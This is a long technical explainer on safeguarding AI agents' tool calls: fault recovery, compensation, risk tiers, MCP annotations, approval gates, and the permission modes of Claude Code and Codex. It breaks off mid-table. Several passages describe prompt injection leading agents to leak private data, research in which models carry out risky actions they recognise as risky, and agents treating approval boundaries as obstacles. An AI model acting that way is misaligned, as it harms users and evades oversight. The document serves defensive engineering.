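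The evidence on recovery is less clear. On 30 customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each call, agents finished cleanly in 57% of runs with Atomix and in 0–7% with six of the alternatives. But restoring a checkpoint and running again reached 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Atomix's result. When the only fault was a failure after the call took effect but before the reply, at a 10% rate, agents finished cleanly in 63% of runs with Atomix and 30% with no protection. When the only fault was duplicate delivery, the figures were 67% and 73%. The researchers wrote simplified versions of the alternatives themselves, so the results don't show how finished products compare.

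#### How Cordon holds effects

*Cordon* pairs its outbox for external actions with what it calls shadow state. If an agent edits 30 files, the edits go into a separate view of the workspace. The agent sees its changes there, but the real files don't change until Cordon has checked the whole step. If the step fails, Cordon discards the view.

In 15 trials with scripted failures, this took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Two standard ways to restore files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the task never continued properly. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials.

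Cordon's main experiment measured policy violations, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, and did not count duplicates. Cordon stopped the violation in all 45 workflows, while adapters modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. The researchers designed the workflows around the risks Cordon targets, which only appear across several steps, so the gap could be smaller in other workflows. When a simulated reviewer approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

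#### Where holding back stops working

The final release is still a single write, and its outcome can be uncertain. If the refund request times out after the gate opens, the harness cannot determine from the timeout whether the refund was issued, as in the middle rows of the crash table. Cordon doesn't resend an action unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

A transaction with two irreversible effects can also stop halfway. If the refund goes out and the email server then fails permanently, no software layered on top of the two services can send the email or reverse the refund. Atomix records which effect succeeded and which failed.

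Delaying a call also works only if later steps don't need its real result. If the model needs the refund number to write the email, the harness must send the refund first. The method also depends on programmers describing each tool correctly. In 200 trials where a tool had the wrong effect class, 17 irreversible effects escaped. Delay therefore suits files and local data best, followed by emails and other actions that can come last. It can't help with a tool that acts through a channel the harness doesn't control.

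### Compensate afterwards

For effects that have to happen before the step is complete, a harness can use a saga, a sequence of steps each with a compensating action. If one step fails, the harness runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) traces the pattern to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem and describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares the compensations when it plans an agent's workflow.

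Suppose the customer wants a new lamp instead of her money:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Reserve a lamp in the warehouse | Release it |
| Book a courier | Cancel the booking and pay a $5 fee |
| Email the delivery date | None |

If no courier is available, the harness releases the lamp and the customer notices nothing. If the warehouse discovers that the lamp is cracked after the email has been sent, the harness can still cancel the courier and release the lamp. But the customer has read the email and may have arranged to stay at home. A second email can correct the first, but it can't undo that. For the same reason, undoing after a failure let through 400 of the 500 unwanted emails in the Atomix test.

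Compensation restores a balance, but it can't change what happened in the meantime. Refunding a double charge of $120 corrects the totals, but the customer's bank may already have refused another payment. After a double refund, the shop has to ask her to return $40 that she may have spent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that payments and messages often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any way to roll back.

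*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* points out that a harness also needs to know which writes took effect. If a $40 refund times out and never goes through, but the harness charges the customer $40 to reverse it, she loses $40.

The compensation is also a write that can fail or time out. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensations fail and checked whether Atomix detected the failures. It correctly labelled outcomes as clean or unresolved in all 600 trials. With this labelling switched off, it reported 36 unresolved cases as clean.

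The harness can run compensations from its log without using the model to plan the cleanup. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Leymann and colleagues (2026) report that, on complex problems, this was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and token use than recovery by a language model. It saves time and tokens but doesn't make any more actions reversible. Compensation works for bookings, reservations and records that the shop can identify and cancel at a known price.

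### Report the outcome as unknown

If the harness can't determine whether the refund went out, it should stop and pass the case to a person. This differs from approval, where a person decides before the agent acts. *Cordon* requires manual review if a crash interrupts a transaction after some of its commands have left receipts, because it can't prove how far the transaction got.

The harness needs a status of "unknown" alongside "succeeded" and "failed". While a refund is unknown, the harness should block further refunds for the same claim until someone resolves the status, because a second agent may otherwise try again. A useful report would read: "Refund of $40 for claim 17, sent at 14:00:00, no reply by 14:00:10. Refund list empty at 14:05. Do not resend before the payment company confirms the outcome." The shop should tell the customer that it is checking her refund and should not say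 that the money is on its way.

The employee can do things the agent can't, such as asking the payment company to search its queue. But an employee who only looks at the refund list and presses "refund" can cause the same duplicate as the agent.

Handing over a case also works only if someone deals with it. Li tested an operator who never answered, and the agents' duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered. Silence did not lead to more duplicates, but the customer's refund would still be unresolved. At the earlier rate of ten lost replies per 1,000 refunds, and ten minutes per case, the shop would need about 100 minutes of an employee's time per 1,000 refunds. An outage could bring many of those cases at once.

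### Choosing a remedy for a tool

The choice depends on facts about the tool that may be missing from its description. MCP's hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that they don't directly cover how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long it stays possible. The shop has to find out and record these details for each tool.

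For every write without a key, the wrapper should record the intent before sending. The developer can then work through these questions:

1. **Can the request set a final value or carry a condition that fails once the effect is in place?** If so, use that form and repeat the identical request after a timeout. The remaining questions don't arise.
2. **Can the call wait until the rest of the step has succeeded?** If so, hold it back and send it last. Whether or not it can wait, the next three questions apply if the reply is unclear.
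3. **Does the service guarantee a maximum delay and offer a reliable way to check?** If so, wait for that delay plus any lag in the list, check once, and resend only if the effect is missing.
4. **Could the shop find a duplicate and cancel it completely at an acceptable cost?** If so, resend, then look for a surplus and cancel it. Keep looking until any late original would have appeared.
5. **Is the answer to all of these no?** Then don't resend, and report the outcome as unknown.

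Applied to the shop's tools, the procedure gives these results:

| Tool | Relevant part of its contract | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Change store credit | Database row with a version number | Conditional write |
| Close a support ticket | Request states the final status | Repeat the same request |
| Reserve a replacement lamp | Free cancellation, and every reservation is visible | Resend and cancel any surplus |
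| Email a receipt | No recall, and no limit on delay | Send last, and report an unclear outcome |
| Refund $40 by card | No key, and no limit on delay | Send after the other checks, and report an unclear outcome |

If a message queue may deliver requests twice, only tools for which the answer to the first question is yes prevent the duplicate. For the other tools, the shop has to compare their effects with its log afterwards.

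## How is a tool assigned to a risk tier?

None of these remedies stops a first refund that should never go out, such as $120 for one broken lamp. That is the gate's job, and it relies on risk tiers. There is no official scale, but published schemes usually have three to five tiers and share most of their criteria:

- Does the call change anything? Looking up an order doesn't, while a refund moves money.
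- Can the shop undo the change? It can delete a draft email, but it can't recall one that the customer has read.
- How many people or records does the call reach? Engineers call this the blast radius. Closing one ticket affects one customer, while closing every open ticket may affect thousands.
- How sensitive is the data? A lamp's price is public, but a customer's address isn't.
- Does anyone outside the organisation see the result? The shop can correct an internal note before a customer hears of it.

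Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, turn such criteria into a rubric for whole AI systems. It has twelve dimensions, including reversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, each scored from 1 to 3. A support agent that can move money would score 3 for its authority to act. Even if it scored 1 on everything else, its average would be only 14/12, or about 1.2. To keep one serious risk from disappearing in an average, ARC puts a system in the top tier if any dimension scores 3. The framework also uses the average to separate low from medium risk, but under its published rules a single score of 2 is enough for the middle tier. Apart from a separate rule for autonomy, the result is therefore

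tier = max(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₂).

A tier describes how bad a wrong call would be, not how likely the call is to be wrong. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, used risk tiers as one of several signals for predicting when a small model's next tool call would fail. The predictor ranked a failing call above a correct one about 83% of the time with the risk signals and about 89% of the time without them. The test had only 52 tasks, so the difference may be chance, but the result gives no reason to treat a low tier as a sign that a call is correct.

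### Four schemes and what they rate

Younesi's taxonomy rates individual calls to calendar, email, file and search tools from R0 to R3. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates 6,108 tools from L1 to L5. Its software chooses which tools to offer an agent for a task, so it has to rate each tool before the agent calls it. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at Barclays, used keywords to sort 920 tools as low risk, 27 as medium and 21 as high. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* sets out rules for AI systems that the university's staff want to deploy.

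| Scheme | What it rates | Definitions, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| R0–R3 | A call with its arguments | R0: read-only. R1: reversible change with little impact. R2: change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy. R3: destructive or hard to reverse. |
| L1–L5 | A tool, from its name and description | L1: read-only, without sensitive access. L2: minor reversible actions, or access to non-sensitive personal data. L3: access to sensitive data, or lasting writes. L4: irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions. L5: large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy. |
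| Keywords | A tool, by keyword group | Low: search, lookup and other reading. Medium: limited writing or creation. High: authentication, outbound messages or dangerous execution. |
| Stanford | A whole AI system | Low: internal information, low-risk data and read-only actions. Moderate: analysis of internal business data, or limited tool use in defined workflows. High: tool calls that affect sensitive data, action across official records without human oversight, or actions that are hard to reverse. |

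The schemes rate read-only tools differently. The L1–L5 rubric puts access to sensitive data at L3 even if the tool changes nothing, while the keyword scheme rates retrieval as low. A tool that lists customers' home addresses could therefore get a middle rating under the rubric and the lowest under the keyword scheme.

Keywords also make the tier depend on what a programmer named the tool. In Tatsat and Shater's list, `run-code` is medium and `python_exec` is high, although both appear to be tools that run whatever program the model writes. Tatsat and Shater call their scheme heuristic, and Younesi describes R0–R3 as a research annotation and not a security standard, so a team can use the definitions but can't cite them as proof that its tiers are right.

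A risk tier for a whole system determines what an organisation must do before and after launch. Stanford, for example, requires a tested off switch and a yearly review for high-risk systems. But when one agent handles both order lookups and refunds, both fall under the same tier. Stanford therefore has a separate list of actions that need a person's approval, including spending, deletions and external communications.

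### Eight calls by the support agent

Suppose the shop applies R0–R3 to its agent. It starts each call at R0 and raises the tier when a higher definition fits:

1. If the call changes something, it is at least R1.
2. If outsiders can see the change, or if it affects money or privacy, it is at least R2.
3. If it destroys something or is hard to reverse, it is R3.

The taxonomy sets no dollar amounts, so the shop has to add its own. It decides it can write off a mistaken refund of up to $100 and treats anything larger as hard to reverse. In the table, the $4,000 refund goes to a hotel that bought 100 lamps. The last column gives the tier the tool would get if the shop rated tools instead of calls.

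| Call | What decides the tier | Call's tier | Tool's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1042 | Reads one order | R0 | R2 |
| Export all orders with addresses | Changes nothing, but exposes every customer's data | R2 | R2 |
| Save a draft reply | The agent can delete it | R1 | R1 |
| Email the warehouse about a broken lamp | Stays inside the shop and is easy to correct | R1 | R2 |
| Email the same text to the customer | An outsider sees it | R2 | R2 |
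| Refund $40 | Moves money, within the limit | R2 | R3 |
| Refund $4,000 | Moves money, over the limit | R3 | R3 |
| Delete a customer's record | Destroys data | R3 | R3 |

Two of these ratings don't strictly fit the definitions. The export is read-only, which is R0 on a literal reading, but Younesi notes that a bulk export can warrant a higher tier than a narrow read by the same tool. The email to the warehouse can't be recalled, which counts against R1, but a second email can easily correct it.

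A rating for the tool has to assume the worst arguments a, because it applies before anyone has seen them:

tier(tool) = max over a of tier(tool, a).

This puts three of the eight calls in a higher tier than their risk warrants, including the order lookup and the small refund, which a support agent makes all day. If the shop rated each tool by its typical call instead, `refund_payment` would be R2, even for the $4,000 refund.

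Rating each call is more precise, but someone has to write a rule for each tool, and the rule has to interpret the arguments correctly. For example, an amount of 4000 means $40 if the payment interface uses cents. A rule for internal email has to check everyone copied in, and even an address at the shop's own domain may be a mailing list that includes an outside supplier.

Another solution is to split the tool. The shop could offer one refund tool that rejects anything over $100 and another without that limit. It could also add an email tool that can only send messages to the warehouse. Each tool's tier would then fit nearly all its calls, which helps if the harness can only set rules for whole tools.

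### What MCP's labels tell a client

MCP has no risk tiers, but a server can attach four true-or-false labels, called annotations, to each tool. A March 2026 post on the blog of Model Context Protocol (2026) explains them and the value that a client should assume when one is missing:

| Annotation | What it indicates when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
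| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside entities | True |

A client that follows these defaults assumes an unlabelled tool can change things, destroy data, do harm when repeated and reach the outside world. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current specification, revised in July 2026, still treats unlabelled tools this cautiously.

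The labels fit the lamp refund poorly. "Destructive" here means the opposite of "additive", and the blog post advises server authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations. A refund adds an entry to a ledger, so an honest author could set the hint to false for `refund_payment`, although the shop may never get the money back. The labels also belong to the tool, not to each call, so they are the same for a $40 refund and a $4,000 one.

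The larger problem is that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Yao and colleagues quote the specification's rule that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The Model Context Protocol's C# documentation page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server.

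A false label is more harmful when it understates a tool's risk than when it overstates it. If a harmless tool is labeled destructive, someone approves a call that needed no approval. If a destructive tool is labeled read-only and the client trusts the label, nobody reviews the deletion. Younesi says that a client must combine the labels with its own list of permitted tools and its own policy, so that it never relies on the server's labels alone. The shop can trust the labels on its refund wrapper because its own developers wrote them, but it has no such reason to trust the labels on a courier-booking tool that an employee found online.

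Few clients make this distinction. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most assume that a user who installs a server trusts it. Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 open-source applications and software kits that run MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Some asked the user with or without the label, and the others ignored it.

### How often are labels missing or wrong?

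Estimates of how many tools carry annotations range widely:

- *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in MCP's official registry and found at least one annotation on 74.0%. A single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four annotations on each. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%.
- *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Servers annotated everything or nothing. Of 194 servers with tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none.
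- *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%.

Even these figures overstate how much a client learns about risk, because many servers set `destructiveHint` on read-only tools, where it has no meaning. In the largest of the three samples, only 12.9% of tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were marked destructive.

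Under the cautious defaults, a missing label is safe but inconvenient. Yao and colleagues calculated how often all 41 programs would question the user if they asked about every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They paired each program with tools that a keyword search had wrongly flagged as destructive. The programs would ask the user in 82.4% of these pairs, compared with 19.9% under their current defaults.

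Wrong labels are more dangerous, and finding them requires reading the code. Yao and colleagues drew 1,000 code repositories from the registry. Two language models read the code behind a sample of the repositories' tools, with a third settling disagreements, and classed 269 tools as destructive. After weighting, about 5.4% of the destructive tools were labelled read-only or non-destructive and ran without any confirmation by the server. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when the researchers allowed for destructive tools that their keyword search had missed.

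Some of these labels may reflect a different definition rather than a mistake, because Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive. The models' labels also tended to be cautious. Two people checked a sample and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

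#### When models assign the tiers

A team with hundreds of tools may want a language model to rate them. For the L1–L5 labels, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen each rated every tool from its name and description. If all three chose the same level, the researchers kept it. If the ratings spanned two neighbouring levels, they took the median, and if the ratings were further apart, they reviewed the tool themselves.

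| Tool collection | All three agreed | One level apart | Two or more levels apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraTool (2,032 tools) | 45.7% | 37.7% | 16.6% |
| Seal-Tools (4,076 tools) | 84.4% | 4.8% | 10.8% |

The descriptions in Seal-Tools are more standardised, which may explain the better agreement there. But agreement among models doesn't show that they are right. A researcher who had not seen the labels rated 150 tools drawn at random from both collections. The researcher's ratings matched the labels exactly for 60.0% of the tools and were within one level for 77.3%. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.362, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

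The remaining 34 of the 150 tools had a gap of at least two levels, which on this scale can separate a minor reversible action from an irreversible one. Most of these tools had vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, and the researcher gave them the higher tier. One person's ratings are also an imperfect standard, but the gaps suggest that an organization that uses models to assign tiers should have a person check every tool that might touch sensitive data, even when the models agree.

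Risk tiers assigned by keyword may not carry over to new tools. Tatsat and Shater trained small classifiers to predict the tier of a model's next tool call from the model's internal state. On new examples from the same data, one classifier was right for 90.3% of 987 calls. Always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%, because few calls were risky. On a benchmark with other tools, the classifiers matched the expected tier in only 44% to 53% of cases. Tatsat and Shater attribute part of the drop to the keyword scheme, which does not reflect any universal standard of what makes a tool risky.

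### Harmless calls that add up to harm

A common objection to risk tiers is that they rate calls one at a time, while some harm comes only from several calls together. The simplest case is addition. An agent that sends 100 refunds of $40 pays out as much as one $4,000 refund, yet each call is R2. The shop can fix this by rating a refund on the running total,

new refund + all earlier refunds to the same customer that day,

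instead of on the new amount alone. With the $100 limit, a third $40 refund brings the total to $120 and moves to R3. The price is that a customer with three broken lamps also reaches R3 although she is owed every dollar. A total per customer also misses refunds spread over many accounts, so the shop needs a second limit on everything the agent pays out in a day.

Calls that run at the same time can each pass a check against such a total and still exceed the limit together. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* describes an agent with €1,500 for a trip that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Either booking fits the budget, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight it can't return. To prevent this, the gate has to add each amount to the total before it releases the call, because a total of completed bookings would still be zero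 when both calls arrive. The paper itself proposes checking the total before anything irreversible happens, which requires tools that can quote a price or hold a booking for a limited time.

The third case involves an agent that can read private data, encounters content from strangers and can send messages to the outside, a combination the writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page or an email, so an attacker who controls one piece of text can get the agent to look up private data and send it out. The shop's support agent combines all three by design, since it reads customers' messages, looks up orders and writes emails.

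The Model Context Protocol post accepts the objection, noting that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and that the risk depends on the session, in which users often combine tools from several servers. It describes a possible defence in which the client marks a session as tainted once a tool brings in untrusted content, then applies stricter rules to later calls. The four existing annotations don't contain enough information for this. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, several of which would help a client recognise the dangerous combination.

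This kind of rule would be too blunt for the support agent. Every conversation begins with a message from outside, so every session would be tainted from the start and every reply would need approval. Narrower tools work better here. The shop can limit the order lookup to the current customer's orders and the email tool to her address on file. A planted instruction then can't make the agent send her another customer's address, as long as the software identifies her without relying on what her message claims.

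Another response is to offer the agent fewer risky tools at once. Li and colleagues' software has an optional filter that allows at most one tool rated L3 or higher in the list it gives the agent. The filter can exceed this limit because it fills any empty places in the list with tools it had set aside. It also hinders tasks that need two such tools.

ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. This rule rates a group of low-risk agents as low risk, even if the agents are dangerous in combination. Finding that danger requires assessing the combination itself, and ARC has a dimension for this called aggregation risk.

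### When a tier goes out of date

A second objection is that a tier describes a tool as it was when someone rated it. Suppose a developer updates the tool that closes support tickets so that it also emails the customer. Calls that were R1 are now R2, but the shop's table still lists them as R1. A tier can also become wrong without any change to the tool, for example if a tool emails the warehouse's mailing list and an outside supplier joins that list.

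Stanford and ARC both require a new assessment when a system's capabilities change, but someone has to notice the change first. Software can detect some of these changes. The shop can store a checksum of each tool's name, description, arguments and annotations next to its tier. If the checksum no longer matches, the gate treats the tool as R3 until someone has reviewed it. The gate has to fetch the current definitions for this check, because a client's copy may be out of date. Under the July 2026 revision, clients may keep a copy of a server's tool list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

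A checksum of a tool's description can't detect a change in the tool's code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises clients to rank a tool lower, disable it or switch to a safer one if it behaves differently from its description. To check for this, the shop can run the tool on a test account and compare its effects with its description. If the shop hosts the server itself, it can also stay on a version it has reviewed.

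With a server that someone else runs, the shop can do neither reliably, because the code may change an hour after the test. The shop can still limit the server's access. If the ticket tool's credentials cover only tickets, a later version can't issue refunds or read the order database, regardless of its description. The shop can then base the tier on the worst damage those credentials allow, which changes only when the shop changes the credentials.

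## How does a tier decide which calls run without approval?

A tier takes effect only when a gate reads it. The gate receives every call the model proposes and either runs it, runs it and notifies an employee, holds it for an employee's approval, or refuses it.

### The gate as an algorithm

The shop gives each tool a base tier, the lowest tier that any of its calls can have, and the gate raises it when a call's arguments or context require. For each call, the gate works through these steps:

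1. If a forbid rule matches the call, refuse it.
2. Look up the tool's base tier. If the tool isn't in the table, or its checksum has changed since the last review, use R3, the highest tier.
3. Apply the rules about arguments, for example that a refund over $100 is R3.
4. Apply the rules about context, for example that a refund is R3 if it brings the customer's total for the day above $100.
5. Run the call if the result is R0 or R1, run it and notify an employee if it is R2, and ask an employee if it is R3.

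If b is the base tier and r₁ to rₙ are the tiers that the rules return, then

tier(call) = max(b, r₁, …, rₙ).

No rule can lower a tier, so adding a rule never lets more calls run without approval. A rule that can't get its input has to return R3. Otherwise, an outage in the database that holds the running totals would let large sums through. The totals also have to come from the shop's own records, because a total supplied by the model could be wrong.

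Here are four of the support agent's calls:

| Call | Base tier | What changes it | Final tier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1042 | R0 | Nothing | R0 | Run |
| Refund $40 for one lamp | R2 | Nothing | R2 | Run and notify |
| Refund $40 for a third lamp on the same day | R2 | The day's total reaches $120 | R3 | Ask |
| Delete a customer's record | R3 | A forbid rule matches | – | Refuse |

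Without the forbid rule, the gate would send the deletion to an employee for approval. The shop refuses it outright because a support agent never needs to delete a customer, so requesting approval would only add the risk that an employee grants it by mistake.

If an employee connects a courier-booking tool but forgets to add it to the table, the gate treats its calls as R3, so someone sees the first booking before it happens and can then give the tool a proper tier. A stricter gate would refuse the call. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends this stricter default, in which the gate blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. New tools then don't work until someone writes a rule for them. To find missing rules in advance, a team can run AWS's gate in a mode that logs its decisions on live traffic without enforcing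 them.

A rough calculation can help to set the dollar limit. If a share p of refunds is wrong, a wrong refund loses the amount L, and a review costs c, then asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

If 1% of refunds are wrong and each review takes three minutes of an employee's time, costing $1.50, review breaks even at a refund of $150. Reviewing a $40 refund would cost $1.50 to prevent an average loss of $0.40, while reviewing a $4,000 refund would prevent an average loss of $40. The calculation assumes that the employee catches every wrong refund and that large refunds are no more likely to be fraudulent than small ones. It is little use for deletions, because their cost is hard to state in dollars.

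### Why the gate is outside the model

The shop could instead put the tiers in its instructions to the model and tell the model to stop before any R3 call. AWS considers this insufficient because an attacker can manipulate a prompt. It recommends a deterministic check that runs before the tool does, however the agent arrived at the call. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* ranks organisations on five levels of maturity, and those on the lowest level leave authorisation to the agent's reasoning.

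Models can also fail to stop when nobody is attacking them. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares what models know about risk with what they do. The researchers started from 144 test cases in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates the tools, and recorded 934 runs by various agents. They selected the runs with risky actions and removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, which left 328.

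Each run is the basis for three tests. In the knowledge test, the model reads a general description of the situation and has to say whether it is risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the identification test, the model answers the same question about the detailed record of the run. In the execution test, the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action, and it passes only if a second model gives its next actions the top safety score.

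| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

The researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 13.3% doesn't describe ordinary work. The first two tests also contained only risky cases, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. Part of the gap between recognising dangers and avoiding them may therefore reflect a readiness to call things risky. Even so, models that recognised most of the dangers when asked seldom avoided them when they had a task to finish. The gap was not clearly smaller for more capable models.

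The nine models are now old, but newer ones also take harmful actions when nothing outside them intervenes, although the evidence comes from different tests. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 without added defences achieved the attacker's goal in 38.7% of runs with instructions planted in outside content. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each mishandled the ambiguous payment errors discussed earlier in more than one run in ten.

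Tang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average execution score of eight models from 14% to 45%. Adding a verifier, which was the same model in a different role, raised it to 69%. The verifier read a general description of the situation, assessed the proposed action and sent back a criticism if it found a risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score hardly changed, at 1.45 out of 3 with the verifier and 1.52 with the guidelines.

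So a model judges an action better when it isn't also trying to complete the task. But the agents with a verifier still failed almost a third of the tests, so a model is a useful second check but a poor substitute for a rule such as "no refund over $100 without an employee", even though the rule covers only the cases its author thought of.

### AWS's three modes

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three modes:

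| Mode | Actions it covers | What happens | Tiers in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The action runs | R0 and R1 |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The action runs, and an operator knows about it | R2 |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The action waits for a person's explicit approval | R3 |

AWS warns against treating every action alike, because that would either slow routine work with reviews or let serious mistakes through unreviewed. It recommends an automatic filter that rejects forbidden actions before they reach a reviewer. Each review request should contain the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far.

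An approval request also needs a time limit. If nobody answers, the request should go to a second reviewer or end in a safe default. For a $4,000 refund, the safe default is to leave the money where it is and tell the hotel that the refund is under review.

In notify mode, the employee learns of an action only after it has happened, so the notification can't prevent it. It can still limit further harm, for instance if an employee sees twelve refunds in an hour and switches off the refund tool. AWS presents the scheme as engineering guidance, without measurements of how much harm it prevents.

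### Permission settings in two coding agents

Assigning one risk tier to a whole tool works badly in coding agents, because a single tool runs any command the model writes, whether it lists a folder or erases it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex handle this differently.

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as follows:

| Mode | What runs without asking |
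|---|---|
| Manual | Reads only |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that a second model approves where auto mode is available |
| `auto` | Everything, with background safety checks |
| `dontAsk` | Only tools approved in advance |
| `bypassPermissions` | Everything |

A deny rule blocks a matching call in every mode, and an ask rule makes Claude Code ask for approval even in the last mode. `acceptEdits` is more permissive than its name suggests, because it also lets `rm` delete files in the working folder without approval.

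When Anthropic introduced auto mode, developers had to switch it on, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in it by default. Anthropic documents a fixed order of decisions for this mode:

1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules come first. Some calls need a further check even if an allow rule matches, such as deletion of the home folder.
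2. Reads and file edits in the working folder run, with exceptions for protected files and for the first read outside the folder.
3. A separate model, called the classifier, judges nearly everything else.

By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier contain the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tools' results, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

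Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. From version 2.1.302, unattended command-line runs start in Manual mode unless the developer sets another mode. Since nobody is there to respond, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or a program grants it.

Codex relies more on what an action can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that typically limits the agent to the current project folder, with network access off by default. A second setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex must ask for approval. As of mid-2026, the `on-request` policy lets it work freely inside the sandbox and ask before acting outside it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask at all, and OpenAI calls this policy "full access" when there are also no sandbox limits.

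A user can also have another model review approval requests. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent answers eligible requests, while the main agent stays under the same sandbox limits. OpenAI says it separates the two because training an agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. This explanation fits the results of Tang and colleagues. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI rules out full access and requires approval for unfamiliar internet domains.

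The sandbox is more predictable than the other design because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement of each command, but it would help the shop less. A refund takes effect at the payment company, so every refund request has to leave the sandbox, and a rule that allows the connection can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one, so the shop still needs a gate that reads the arguments.

### Hiding risky tools until the task needs them

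A gate judges a call that the model has already proposed. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, act earlier by leaving risky tools out of the list that the model sees. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), gives each tool a contract with a risk level of low, medium or high, the facts it requires (R), the facts it produces, and the facts that authorise its use (α). If s is the set of facts established so far, a medium- or high-risk tool can appear only if

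R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s.

For the lamp, `refund_payment` might require the charge's identifier and, as authorisation, the fact `claim_approved`. At first the model sees only the order lookup. The refund tool appears in the list when the shop's claims system records an approved claim. A tool must also be the next step on a path to the goal, so the refund tool never appears for a customer who only asks for a delivery date.

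RACG chooses among the possible paths by adding the cost of each tool, set to 1 in the experiments, and a penalty for risk:

score = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk,

where risk is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Suppose one high-risk call reaches the goal, but so do three low-risk calls. The scores are 1 + 4λ and 3, so RACG takes the safer path if λ is greater than 0.5. If a required authorisation is missing, it offers a tool that can establish it, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can, it offers no risky action and asks for help.

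Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files, and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. They planted an instruction to misuse such a tool, worded in three different ways, and used a simple program as the agent. The program followed the planted instruction whenever the tool was visible.

| Method of choosing tools | Average number of risky tools visible | Attacks that succeeded | Text sent per task, in tokens |
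|---|---|---|---|
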